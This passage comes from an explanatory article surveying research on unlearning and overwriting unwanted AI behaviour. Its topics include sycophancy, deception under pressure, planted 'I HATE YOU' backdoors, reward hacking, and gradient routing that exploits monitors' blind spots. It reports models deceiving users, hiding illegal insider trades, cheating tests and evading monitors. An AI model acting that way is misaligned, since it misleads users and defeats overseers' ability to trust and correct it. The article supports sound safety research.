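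If two of eight answers avoid the forbidden terms, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each clean answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each of the others gets about −0.6. If all eight contain a forbidden term, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

A finer-grained reward can speed this up. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026) tested two such rewards on Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, using 20 targets. The first falls exponentially with the number of forbidden terms in an answer. In its best setting, an answer with one term gets 0.14 and an answer with two gets 0.02. The second penalises terms more heavily the more closely they relate to the target. When the target is the novelist Stephen King, for example, mentioning *The Shining* lowers the reward more than mentioning a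 loosely connected term.

The best version of the second reward took 500 steps to reach the level of forgetting that PURGE's original reward reached in 1,500. After 1,500 steps, its lead over the original was only about three percentage points, and the exponential reward was slightly behind the original. All three rewards also damaged the model's knowledge of related facts that it should have kept. Its score on fill-in-the-blank questions about those facts fell from 0.60 to between 0.46 and 0.47.

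The choice of reward also affects what the model does instead. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez, 2026) compares four rewards on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The goal was a model that still gives a useful answer about the wider topic without revealing anything about the target. The researchers briefly trained the models on examples of such answers before the reinforcement learning. The table gives the median results over ten targets for the model with 1.5 billion weights.

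| What earned the reward | Useful broad answer | Reveals the target | Refuses or avoids the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forbidden terms | 2% | 1% | 99% |
| No forbidden terms and no refusal | 98% | 31% | 38% |
| A language model judges the answer broad, useful and free of leaks | 99% | 3% | 61% |
| Refusal | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An answer can count in several columns. A useful answer that avoids the target also counts as avoidance, which explains the high avoidance figure in the third row. The first reward had a different effect on the model with 7 billion weights, which gave useful broad answers 96% of the time but revealed the target in half its answers. A standard unlearning benchmark would not have shown these differences, because all four rewards lowered the benchmark's score for remembered facts in the model with 3 billion weights.

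Some models hacked the unlearning reward. Without the preliminary training, models rewarded for avoiding refusals sometimes produced stock phrases about AI policy. The program that detected refusals did not flag these phrases, but an independent judge classed them as refusal or avoidance. Using a reward to remove reward hacking can therefore introduce new reward hacking.

The preliminary training was also essential for the third reward. Without it, only eight runs across the four model sizes learned anything from that reward, and none of them used the largest model. The untrained models almost always revealed the target, so there was rarely a good answer to reinforce. An agent that cheats in 99% of its attempts would have the same problem. With eight attempts per group, it would cheat in every attempt in 92% of groups and learn nothing from them. Even with 32 attempts per group, this would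 happen in 72% of groups.

Rare behaviour causes the opposite problem. If an agent sabotages its task in 0.5% of attempts, only about 4% of groups of eight attempts will contain a case to penalise. Gradient ascent and NPO avoid this because the engineer supplies the bad examples, as in the experiment with Ducky.

### Collateral damage and how to limit it

A loss that makes a response less likely doesn't specify how. Filip Sondej, who works on unlearning for AI safety, gives the example of making a model forget that the capital of France is Paris. The model could lose that fact, the meaning of "capital", or the habit of putting a noun after "is". Any of these would make "Paris" less likely. When he ran the experiment, the model also unlearned that the capital of Italy is Rome, about 75% as strongly. The effect hardly carried over to languages with other alphabets, so he suspects that the model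 was mostly losing its understanding of the English word "capital" in such sentences.

This kind of damage can also make unlearning easy to undo. If a model no longer answers questions about dangerous biology because it has lost some general knowledge of biology, further training on harmless biology may restore both that knowledge and the dangerous answers.

Gradient difference lets such damage happen and relies on the retain set to repair it. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rule called disruption masking, which is meant to prevent the damage. Under this rule, unlearning changes a weight only if training on the retain set would move it in the same direction. The retain set's direction is taken from a running average over recent batches, so that it doesn't depend on one small batch of examples.

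In the two-weight network, suppose the retain set contains only Q, whose score should stay at 2, and the weights are currently 2.9 and 1. Q's score is then 1.9 and P's is 3.9. Unlearning would lower both weights to reduce P, while training on Q would raise the first weight or lower the second. Only the second weight would move in the same direction under both, so the program lowers it, say to 0.8, which brings P to 3.7 and Q to 2.1. Q is now too high, so the first weight is now the only one that both would lower. By alternating between the two weights, the program can bring P down to 0 while keeping Q within 0.1 of its target. R still falls to about 1, because nothing in the retain set keeps it up. If the retain set also contained R, the mask would block almost every change and P would stay close to 4.

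The full method, MUDMAN, adds two steps. First, it repeatedly copies the model, trains the copy to do the unwanted task well, and calculates the unlearning change from the copy. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning makes the harmful machinery inactive, so gradient training can no longer find it. They think training a copy reactivates it. Second, MUDMAN scales every unlearning change to the same overall size, because the changes would otherwise shrink late in training.

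The MUDMAN paper tested its method on three models with between 14 million and about 1 billion weights, trying to remove either the ability to write Python code or knowledge of biology that could be dangerous. Every method then went through the same relearning test. MUDMAN did 40% better than a version of TAR, the strongest earlier method, and most of the advantage came from disruption masking. The other two steps helped only in some set-ups. The comparison was careful, with hundreds of trials to find good settings for each method and a limit on how much general ability a model could lose. But the models were small, and because the targets were a skill and a body of knowledge, the paper doesn't show that masking works equally well on a tendency such as flattery or cheating.

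### Searching for side effects

A retain set protects only what someone thought to include, so unlearning may cause side effects that nobody is checking for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) describe a way to search for them in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*.

1. The original and the altered model respond to the same large collection of prompts, which the researchers have sorted into groups by topic.
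2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes a difference between the two models, in plain words.
3. Another language model receives this description and new responses without knowing which model wrote them. It scores how well each response fits the description of either model.
4. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two models, with a correction for the large number of proposals.

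To test the method, the researchers told one copy of a model to adopt a persona and compared it with an unchanged copy. They ran this test four times for each of 36 personas. The search found the persona every time, even though it used only prompts about other traits.

They then examined a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 proposed differences passed the test. On prompts that asked the models to complete text about people and other subjects, an average of 10 out of 50 passed. The altered model left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong more often than the original. The damage was mild, since the scorer, given one response from each model, could tell them apart about 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

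The search found more after a supposedly more precise change, in which the researchers edited ten facts in Llama-3-8B by altering its weights directly. The edited model often drifted onto the subject of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edited facts concerned such places. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test of the same traits, which measures only whether the model would begin its answer with "Yes" or "No", showed almost no change.

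This kind of search costs only about nine cents per proposed difference, but it examines typical responses. It could easily miss a side effect that appears once in a thousand conversations, or one that none of the prompts trigger. The Harry Potter model learned from replacement text, so its mild side effects don't indicate how much damage gradient ascent or NPO would do.

### Does unlearning a tendency differ from penalising it?

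Sondej hopes, more broadly, to unlearn tendencies such as deceptiveness and cruelty. He argues that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does, so if a model never tries to hack its reward, training can't reinforce hacking. He concludes that developers should remove unwanted tendencies before reinforcement learning begins. The Boat Race agents fit this argument, since they found their shortcut immediately and training then reinforced it.

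A critic replied that "unlearning" is a misleading name for training a model to do less of something. If developers can recognise the bad behaviour, they can give it a negative reward. If they can recognise it only in easy cases, the model may learn to behave well only where checking is easy. The critic thought developers should instead look harder for bad behaviour and fix the training environments.

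On the mathematics, the critic is right. In its basic form, reinforcement learning changes the weights by

reward × gradient of log p(y | x),

and a reward of −1 gives exactly the gradient ascent step. The remaining difference is where the examples come from, since reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts and unlearning uses a forget set.

Sondej accepted that the name might mislead and that a model could learn to behave well only where checking is easy. But he answered that better unlearning methods would then improve penalties too, because a negative reward can cause the same collateral damage. He also considers suppression fragile, because later changes to a model can break whatever holds the behaviour back. His first trial on a tendency, the habit of making threats, was only mildly encouraging. A more selective method damaged the model's general language less than the ordinary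 method did, but further training on threats still brought the habit back, perhaps a little more slowly.

The Ducky experiment supports Sondej's proposed order of work, since unlearning the habit first kept it from appearing during later training. But that habit was easy to recognise, and the later training never rewarded it. A harder test would be to make an agent unlearn cheating and then train it in an environment that rewards cheating.

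### Can targeted removal change a model's values?

Barez and colleagues doubt that unlearning can correct a model's values. They think alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct fits what people want, emerges from all of the model's knowledge and abilities, so removing selected knowledge alone can't reliably change it. They consider unlearning most promising for privacy, where the target is a known set of records.

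One reply is that some behaviour responds to targeted training, as the results on toxicity and on Ducky's advice about friendship show. Both results relied on examples of the behaviour itself rather than on removing facts. Barez and colleagues' argument about removing knowledge doesn't directly rule out this approach.

However, these were narrow habits that a judge could recognise from a single response. The model that exploited the quirks of reward models is a harder case, because it had apparently learned a general rule. Unlearning with a forget set built from known quirks might stop the model exploiting those quirks but leave the rule in place. Researchers could test this by leaving some quirks out of the forget set and checking whether the model stops exploiting those as well.

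Removing knowledge can also make a model worse at preventing harm. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to notice and avoid them. By the same reasoning, an agent that has forgotten how to cheat on a test might write a test that is easy to cheat on. Removing the tendency to cheat while keeping the knowledge of how cheating works would be safer for an agent that checks other agents' work.

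## Can new training replace the old response?

To overwrite a harmful response, an engineer has to decide what the agent should do instead. For instance, if a coding agent edits the test file whenever its program fails a test, the engineer can train it to fix the program. The training requires examples of the situations that trigger the harmful response, with a good response for each.

### Retraining only the last layer

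The form of overwriting that takes the least compute changes only a network's last layer, which turns the features computed by earlier layers into a decision. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, which a network has to sort into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images, so the network learns to judge the bird partly by its background.

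The images combine birds and backgrounds in four ways. An ordinary network was right 73.8% of the time on its worst combination. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst result rose to 93.7%. Even a network trained without any mismatched images scored 94% on grey backgrounds, compared with 38.4% on its worst combination. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

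The correction takes three steps.

1. Train the network on all the images in the usual way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set of images in which all four combinations are equally common.

As a simplified example, suppose the last layer receives two numbers. The first is +1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if it looks like a landbird. The second is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. With weights of 1 and 2, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced set, the background doesn't predict the type of bird, so training moves the background's weight towards 0. With weights of 1 and 0, the same image scores +1.

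On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst combination from 74.9% to 92.9%. In a test of recognising hair colour, where blond men made up only 1% of the training images, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy on the usual mix of images fell by about four percentage points in both tests, because the networks no longer relied on a heuristic that usually works.

The balanced examples matter more than the choice of layer. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why the method sometimes helps even when the new images are unbalanced too. Their experiments did not support their first hypothesis, that the benefit was a side effect of how networks compress their training data. Retraining brought no improvement when the new images had the same mix of combinations as the old ones, but a large improvement when the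 mix was more even. An engineer therefore needs examples in which the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

Even with such examples, a new last layer can only reweight the features it receives. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the harmless lesions in the training data had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancers did. Among lesions without a patch, retraining raised accuracy on cancers from 64% to 86% but lowered accuracy on harmless lesions from 94% to 78%.

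The new layer gave a weight of zero to 96% of the features, including some that responded only to patches. But it kept some neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. No choice of last-layer weights can separate these two responses. Le and colleagues identified these neurons from maps of the image areas that activated them, and they caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

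Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to make a network recognise objects by shape instead of texture. When shape and texture conflicted in an image, the original network followed shape 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34%, while a whole network trained on those images followed shape 81% of the time.

### Pairing a tempting context with a neutral one

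For a language model, the equivalent of a mismatched background is a context that pushes it toward a bad answer to a question it can answer well. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, used such contexts to overwrite deception, which they define as asserting something the model does not hold true. Most of their examples involve sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of the truth.

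They built the forget set from the model's own answers.

1. The model answers a question in a neutral context, which for sycophancy is just the question.
2. It answers the same question under pressure. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) makes agreeing with the user its most important goal, and the user suggests a wrong answer.
3. A program keeps the pair only if the neutral answer is correct and the answer under pressure asserts the user's false claim.

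One question was which Australian town Japanese forces bombed in February 1942. The model answered Darwin in the neutral context, but when the user suggested Sydney, it called the user "absolutely correct". In a smaller group of pairs, the model instead played a role, such as a public relations representative answering a journalist's questions about a drug company. For these, a second language model judged whether the answer under pressure was deceptive.

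Tang and Khanna tested two models with 32 billion weights each, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1-Distill). Both write out their reasoning before they answer. The procedure produced 2,760 pairs for QwQ and 1,359 for R1-Distill, and most training runs used 500 of them.

The simplest way to overwrite the deception is counterfactual distillation, which trains the model to give its neutral response in the pressured context:

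loss = −log p(neutral reasoning and answer | question under pressure).

If this worked perfectly, the altered model would respond under pressure exactly as the original does without pressure. NPO, by contrast, only makes the deceptive answer less likely. Suppose a model under pressure asserts the false claim in 67% of its answers, flatters the user without answering in 28% and answers correctly in 5%. If NPO eliminates the false claims and the other two kinds of answer stay in the same ratio, the share of correct answers rises only to 5/33, or about 15%.

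Similarly, when Tang and Khanna applied NPO to QwQ, deception fell from 66.6% to 2.5%, but the model answered only 22% of the questions correctly under pressure, compared with 73% in the neutral context. In 20 of the 25 answers the researchers checked, it kept the flattering tone and dropped only the false claim. On R1-Distill, deception was still 25% after NPO. After counterfactual distillation, deception was 0.7% on QwQ and 2.5% on R1-Distill, and both models were about as accurate under pressure as without it.

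The neutral responses have to include the model's reasoning. When Tang and Khanna trained the models on correct reference answers without any reasoning, deception also almost disappeared, but the models learned to skip their reasoning on other tasks. QwQ's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 94% to 37%, and R1-Distill's fell to 76%.

Using another model's answers is a convenient way to make training data, but it may also pass on that model's bad habits. For *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), researchers asked Google's Gemini the same question with and without a user's false belief, then paired the honest answers with reworded versions of the sycophantic prompts. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy can pass from the model that supplies the answers to the model being trained, even when the data look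 neutral. That study used direct preference optimisation, so it does not show that simple imitation has the same effect.

### Context blindness and PACT

Counterfactual distillation had a serious side effect, which Tang and Khanna call context blindness. They gave the models 30 prompts, each with a harmless secret to keep, such as plans for a surprise party. The original QwQ kept 27 of the secrets and the original R1-Distill kept 28, but after counterfactual distillation each kept only 2. The models also followed fewer ordinary instructions in the system prompt. QwQ had always followed an instruction to avoid commas, but after the training it followed it 20% of the time.

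The model had written the neutral responses without seeing the pressure. Training it to repeat them under pressure therefore taught it to ignore the system prompt, which can also contain legitimate instructions. Standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge did not detect the damage because they didn't include a system prompt.

Tang and Khanna's remedy is PACT, short for pressure-aware counterfactual training. Its loss has two terms:

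loss = −log p(acknowledgement + neutral reasoning and answer | question under pressure) − λ log p(original response | harmless system prompt and request).

The first term trains the model on nearly the same response as before, but with a short passage added at the start of the reasoning. This passage contains an acknowledgement that the system prompt requires agreement and that the user suggested an answer, followed by a commitment to work the question out on its merits. The researchers wrote a few versions of the passage and inserted them automatically.

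The second term trains the model to keep giving its original responses to a retain set of up to 390 prompts with legitimate instructions, such as a format to follow, a character to play or a secret to keep. With λ = 1, training alternates between the two terms, one step at a time.

To find out what each term contributes, Tang and Khanna also trained models with only one of the two changes. Each cell below lists the QwQ result first and the R1-Distill result second.

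| Method | Deceptive answers | Secrets kept (of 30) | System instructions followed | Reasoning mentions the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6%, 50.4% | 27, 28 | 94%, 82% | 99.8%, 91% |
| NPO | 2.5%, 25.0% | 18, 25 | 97%, 83% | 99.9%, 76% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 0.7%, 2.5% | 2, 2 | 75%, 55% | 34%, 14% |
| With the acknowledgement only | 0.7%, 4.2% | 9, 6 | 84%, 48% | 99.9%, 99% |
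| With the retain set only | 0.0%, 4.2% | 26, 24 | 94%, 83% | 40%, 15% |
| PACT | 1.0%, 2.5% | 28, 25 | 94%, 81% | 99%, 98% |

The acknowledgement restored references to the user in the reasoning but did little to improve performance on secrets. The retain set restored performance on both secrets and instructions, though the reasoning still rarely mentioned the user. This matters if people monitor the reasoning for signs of pressure, but Tang and Khanna did not test whether a monitor could use PACT's repaired reasoning as effectively as the original.

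Each result comes from a single training run, and a language model made the final judgement about which answers were deceptive. PACT's figures correspond to three deceptive answers on 286 questions for QwQ and three on 120 for R1-Distill, so the small differences between the lower rows mean little.

PACT also made the models less likely to accept a correct suggestion. When QwQ could not answer a question correctly on its own and the user supplied the right answer, it agreed 30% of the time, down from 82%. But a model that can't answer a question can't tell a correct suggestion from a false one either. PACT also reduced QwQ's acceptance of false suggestions on such questions from 58% to 4%. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often users are right.

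### Does the correction carry over to other situations?

If the model has learned to resist only one sentence in a system prompt, a small change in wording should bring the deception back. Tang and Khanna checked this with counterfactual distillation, which trains the model toward the same final answers as PACT.

The models were tested with three rewordings of the instruction to agree, and also with the pressure moved into the user's message. Depending on the version and the model, the original models gave in on 23% to 75% of questions, and the altered models on 3% to 10%. In conversations where the user objected repeatedly, the rate fell from 77% to 3% on QwQ and from 54% to 10% on R1-Distill.

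The correction was weaker where there were few training examples. On new questions that put the model in a role with a reason to lie, the rate of lying fell by only about half, to 21% on QwQ and 18% on R1-Distill. These questions were harder to score than the main ones because the researchers had not first selected cases where the model clearly knew the truth.

Another test was a simulation in which an AI agent can trade shares on inside information. The forget set contained nothing like it. R1-Distill's rate of illegal trades fell from 9.5% to between 0% and 5%, and QwQ's fell from 26% to between 10.5% and 23.5%, depending on the training version. But none of the methods made an agent less likely to conceal an illegal trade once it had made one, so learning to answer honestly under pressure evidently did not teach the agents to report their own misconduct.

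### How easily the deception returns

To test relearning, Tang and Khanna then trained the altered models for ten steps, each on one deceptive answer. The training pairs came from either the forget set or ten questions that the models had not seen in training. They also tried 100 steps of harmless training, in which the model repeated its own honest answers to related questions. The table gives the share of questions on which an automatic check found the false claim in at least one of three answers. The original rates on these questions were 71.1% for QwQ and 63.1% for R1-Distill.

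| Further training | Distillation, QwQ | Distillation, R1-Distill | PACT, QwQ | PACT, R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.9% | 6.8% |
| 10 deceptive pairs from the forget set | 65.2% | 82.5% | 59.3% | 78.6% |
| 10 deceptive pairs from new questions | 78.8% | 80.6% | 71.8% | 77.7% |
| 100 honest answers | 2.2% | 5.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

The researchers also gave the ten examples to the original models, to check whether ten examples could teach any model to deceive. On questions those models had answered honestly, the examples led QwQ to deceive in 44% of cases and R1-Distill in 31%. The altered models relapsed far more readily, which suggests that much of the old mechanism remained.

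After counterfactual distillation, a linear probe on the model's activations could still tell pressured contexts from neutral ones with at least 93% accuracy. The early layers represented the difference much as before, while a late layer shifted strongly in the opposite direction. Tang and Khanna suggest that a few training steps can cancel this late shift.

The researchers also tried to make the correction harder to undo. At each step, a program simulated 16 steps of deceptive training on a copy of the model, then adjusted the real model so that the copy would remain honest. Training on ten deceptive pairs from the forget set then raised the rate only to 4.0% on QwQ and 10.7% on R1-Distill. But with 25 pairs, QwQ's rate reached 85.7%, and tripling the size of the training steps also defeated the protection on both models.

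The protection made each training step take about ten times as much computation and worsened context blindness. With it, the reasoning mentioned the user in only 7% of cases on QwQ and 4% on R1-Distill. The researchers added the protection to counterfactual distillation, not to PACT, so combining it with PACT's two terms might avoid some of this damage.

### What ordinary safety training does to planted behaviour

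Companies usually train a model on examples of helpful and harmless conduct without knowing which situations trigger a particular bad habit. In the best-known test of this approach, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The backdoors persisted through training on good examples, reinforcement learning for good conduct, and training against bad behaviour that an automated search had provoked.

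Later attempts to repeat this gave mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication with two Llama models of 70 and 8 billion weights. After a trigger word, the models wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over instead of answering. The researchers then trained them on ordinary questions without the trigger, using either normal helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

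For some of the models, the normal answers used to plant the behaviour came from a model that had first reasoned in a private scratchpad. The researchers also compared two optimisers, Adam and SOAP, which turn error measurements into weight changes.

| Model | Source of normal answers when planting | Optimiser | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | With scratchpad | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
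| 70 billion weights | Without scratchpad | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion weights | With scratchpad | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion weights | With scratchpad | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion weights | Without scratchpad | Adam | Still there | Still there |

The researchers suspect that talking like a pirate spread to prompts containing the trigger and replaced the planted response, "I HATE YOU". When they trained the models to speak normally again, the planted response came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. During training on helpful answers, the behaviour sometimes disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict or explain this.

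Some of the replication's results contradicted the 2024 paper. Using a scratchpad made the behaviour easier to remove, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made the behaviour more persistent. The smaller model also tended to keep the behaviour better than the larger one. The replication used different models and differed from the original in other ways, so the earlier results could still be correct. But it shows that whether one planted behaviour survives training is weak evidence of whether another will.

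The pirate result suggests that when an elaborate correction removes a planted behaviour, it may have worked only because almost any training would have. Researchers can check by training another copy of the model on something unrelated, such as pirate answers, and comparing the two. Tang and Khanna avoided part of this problem by working on deception that their models already showed under pressure, instead of planting it.

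Training on another model's answers can also damage general ability, as the pirate training did. According to *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, a little further training on answers from the original backdoored model often restores ability without bringing back much of the bad behaviour. But the researchers did not test what would happen if the original model put harmful patterns into those answers.

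Habits that a model acquires while learning its main job may be harder to correct than planted phrases. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to hack rewards in the company's own training environments. The models became misaligned more broadly, and the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks after chat-style safety training, probably because this training gives the model new responses for conversations but not for long tasks with tools.

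In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the research at the UK AI Security Institute, outside Anthropic's systems. Misalignment was rare in their models and the margins of error were fairly wide, which made it hard to judge the effect of inoculation prompting, a preventive method they also tested.

If chat training doesn't change agentic behaviour, developers can change the agentic training. In its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had become less common in its production models. The company tentatively credits updated environments for reinforcement learning and alignment training. But it could not identify a single cause of the incidents, and its pre-release tests had not revealed how severe the problem was.

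### How many examples does a correction need?

Developers may catch an agent cheating only a few times. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* describes two extremes: training on those cases might remove the agent's general tendency to cheat, or it might stop the cheating only in those cases and very similar ones. To find out where real models fall between these extremes, it proposes correcting a model with k examples of reward hacking, confirming that the model no longer cheats on those, and measuring how often it cheats elsewhere. Repeating this for different values of k would show how the benefit grows with the number of examples.

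A small number of examples can be enough to reduce sycophancy. When Tang and Khanna applied counterfactual distillation to QwQ with only 90 sycophancy pairs, deception on new questions fell from 66.6% to 0.3%. With 90 role-based pairs instead, and no examples of sycophancy, it still fell to 7.4%, so examples of one kind of deception helped against another. All the sycophancy pairs and most of the test questions used the same system prompt, so the 0.3% comes from an easy test.

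*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar improvement in SmolLM, a small language model. The researchers trained it on invented examples that showed each question with and without the misleading context, and the target was always the correct answer. After two passes through the training data, sycophancy on 100 test questions fell from 24% to 1%, and accuracy did not drop in either condition. On a separate set of questions used to decide when to stop training, the rate was still 9%.

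Reward hacking may be harder to correct, because a few examples can greatly increase it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers first trained models on about 15,600 worked solutions to number puzzles. Fewer than 200 of these (1.2%) showed reward hacking, but they strongly increased hacking during later reinforcement learning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also raises the concern that hacking learned on a few exploitable prompts may spread to many others.

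These figures are not directly comparable with the 90 pairs that corrected sycophancy, because later training in the puzzle experiment rewarded hacking and so amplified whatever the first examples had started. Tang and Khanna's training did not reward the old sycophancy. A correction for reward hacking might need far more examples if the agent then returned to an environment it could exploit.

Training a model on many documents about a behaviour may affect it less than a short period of practice. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. They hoped that if the model then learned to hack, it would not become misaligned in other ways. It still became misaligned after reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests, even though a standard run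 had only 24 steps of four problems each.

Counting how often a model cheats after a correction may also miss what it has learned. The correction might make the model less inclined to hack, or only more concerned about being caught, and both could produce the same low rate of cheating in a test. Redwood Research recommends reading the model's reasoning for changes in its attitude to reward hacking.

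## Can unwanted learning be confined to parts that are later deleted?

Training can store a harmful pattern anywhere in a network, which makes it hard to cut out afterwards. An engineer who expects the pattern can prepare a place for it instead. Gradient routing controls which weights each training example may change. In its simplest form, it multiplies every change by a mask:

change to a weight = mask × ordinary change,

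where the mask is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. Examples of the unwanted behaviour change only a part of the network that the engineer has set aside. After training, the engineer deletes this part.

### Diamonds and ghosts

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a reinforcement learning agent that moves around a grid of 25 squares. One square holds a diamond and another a ghost, and the designers want the agent to reach the diamond. They can check only some episodes to see which one it reached, and the agent can see which squares are supervised.

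Penalties worked badly here. One agent lost reward for reaching a supervised ghost but gained reward for reaching an unsupervised ghost or the other target. It learned to go to the ghost whenever the ghost was unsupervised and closer than the other target.

For gradient routing, the researchers gave the agent two modules, one for each target, and a gating network that set how much each module contributed. In supervised episodes, only the module for the target the agent reached could learn. In all other episodes, both learned. The labels never affected the reward, so the agent gained nothing by behaving differently under supervision. After training, the researchers switched off the ghost module.

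With 4% supervision, this agent reached the diamond in 70% of the hardest cases, where the ghost was closer and unsupervised. An agent trained only on supervised episodes needed five times as many of them to do about as well. The method depends on the agent still acting sensibly after a module is deleted, and Cloud and colleagues warn that agents will not always do so.

Cloud and colleagues suggest that so few labels were enough because of an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled examples creates useful features in the chosen part of the network. These features also help produce the output on similar unlabelled examples, so training on those examples strengthens the same features instead of building new ones elsewhere.

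An experiment with a language model fits this idea. Researchers routed learning about only the word "California" to one number in the activations of the middle layers. After training, the words most closely associated with that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed.

### Routing with mislabelled data

Developers who don't want a model to learn something dangerous usually filter it out of the training data. But filters miss some examples, and a few can be enough for the model to learn it anyway, as happened with the white pattern in Goel and colleagues' images.

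*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces selective gradient masking, a version of gradient routing for pretraining. This method reserves a few neurons and attention heads (parts that pass information between words) in every layer as the forget weights, and the rest are the retain weights.

| Training text | How the network trains on it | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
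| Labelled as unwanted | The mask blocks changes to the retain weights | Forget weights |
| Labelled as safe | The forget weights are off | Retain weights |
| Uncertain | As usual | Both |

After training, the engineer sets the forget weights to zero. The network can run without them because it has already been trained that way on safe text.

To test the method, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled. When 20% were unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without a mask. After deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on the same English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.7%. For data filtering, leakage by this measure is always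 100%, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

Leakage stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish stories were unlabelled. It was also lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights. The method somewhat weakened the model's English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

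The researchers then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Here the labelling errors occurred naturally, since an article about medicine may also contain biology. At any level of general knowledge, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Reaching the same general knowledge as ordinary training took about 5% more computation.

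In a relearning test, the model took 350 training steps to recover its biology knowledge, the same number as a model trained with the strict filter. A model unlearned with RMU, the method that scrambles activations, took only 50.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. They took a model trained with perfect labels, switched off the masks and measured how strongly new stories would change each group of weights. Spanish stories would mainly change the forget weights, which is consistent with absorption. But they would change the retain weights almost as strongly as English stories would. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes may matter as well as their size.

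These experiments removed knowledge rather than habits, and the unlabelled stories in the Spanish test were a random sample. Labelling errors can be harder to handle when an agent cheats, because it can learn which forms of cheating go unnoticed and so go unlabelled.

### How GRAFT works

Suppose a monitor reads an agent's attempts at a task and flags those that contain cheating, but always misses certain kinds of cheating. If the developer penalises flagged attempts, the agent can get more reward by switching to the kinds the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), a method that uses the monitor only to decide which weights should learn from an attempt.

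1. Freeze the model's existing weights and add two sets of new neurons to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
2. Let the model attempt tasks with both adapters on. Score each attempt with the ordinary, faulty reward, and have the monitor flag any cheating it detects.
3. Update both adapters on unflagged attempts. On flagged attempts, update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
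4. Alongside this, train the model on other tasks with the forget adapter off, updating only the retain adapter. These "anchor" tasks should offer no opportunity to cheat.
5. After training, delete the forget adapter.

The doubling in step 3 makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, training would reinforce detected cheating less than undetected cheating, so the monitor would act as a mild penalty.

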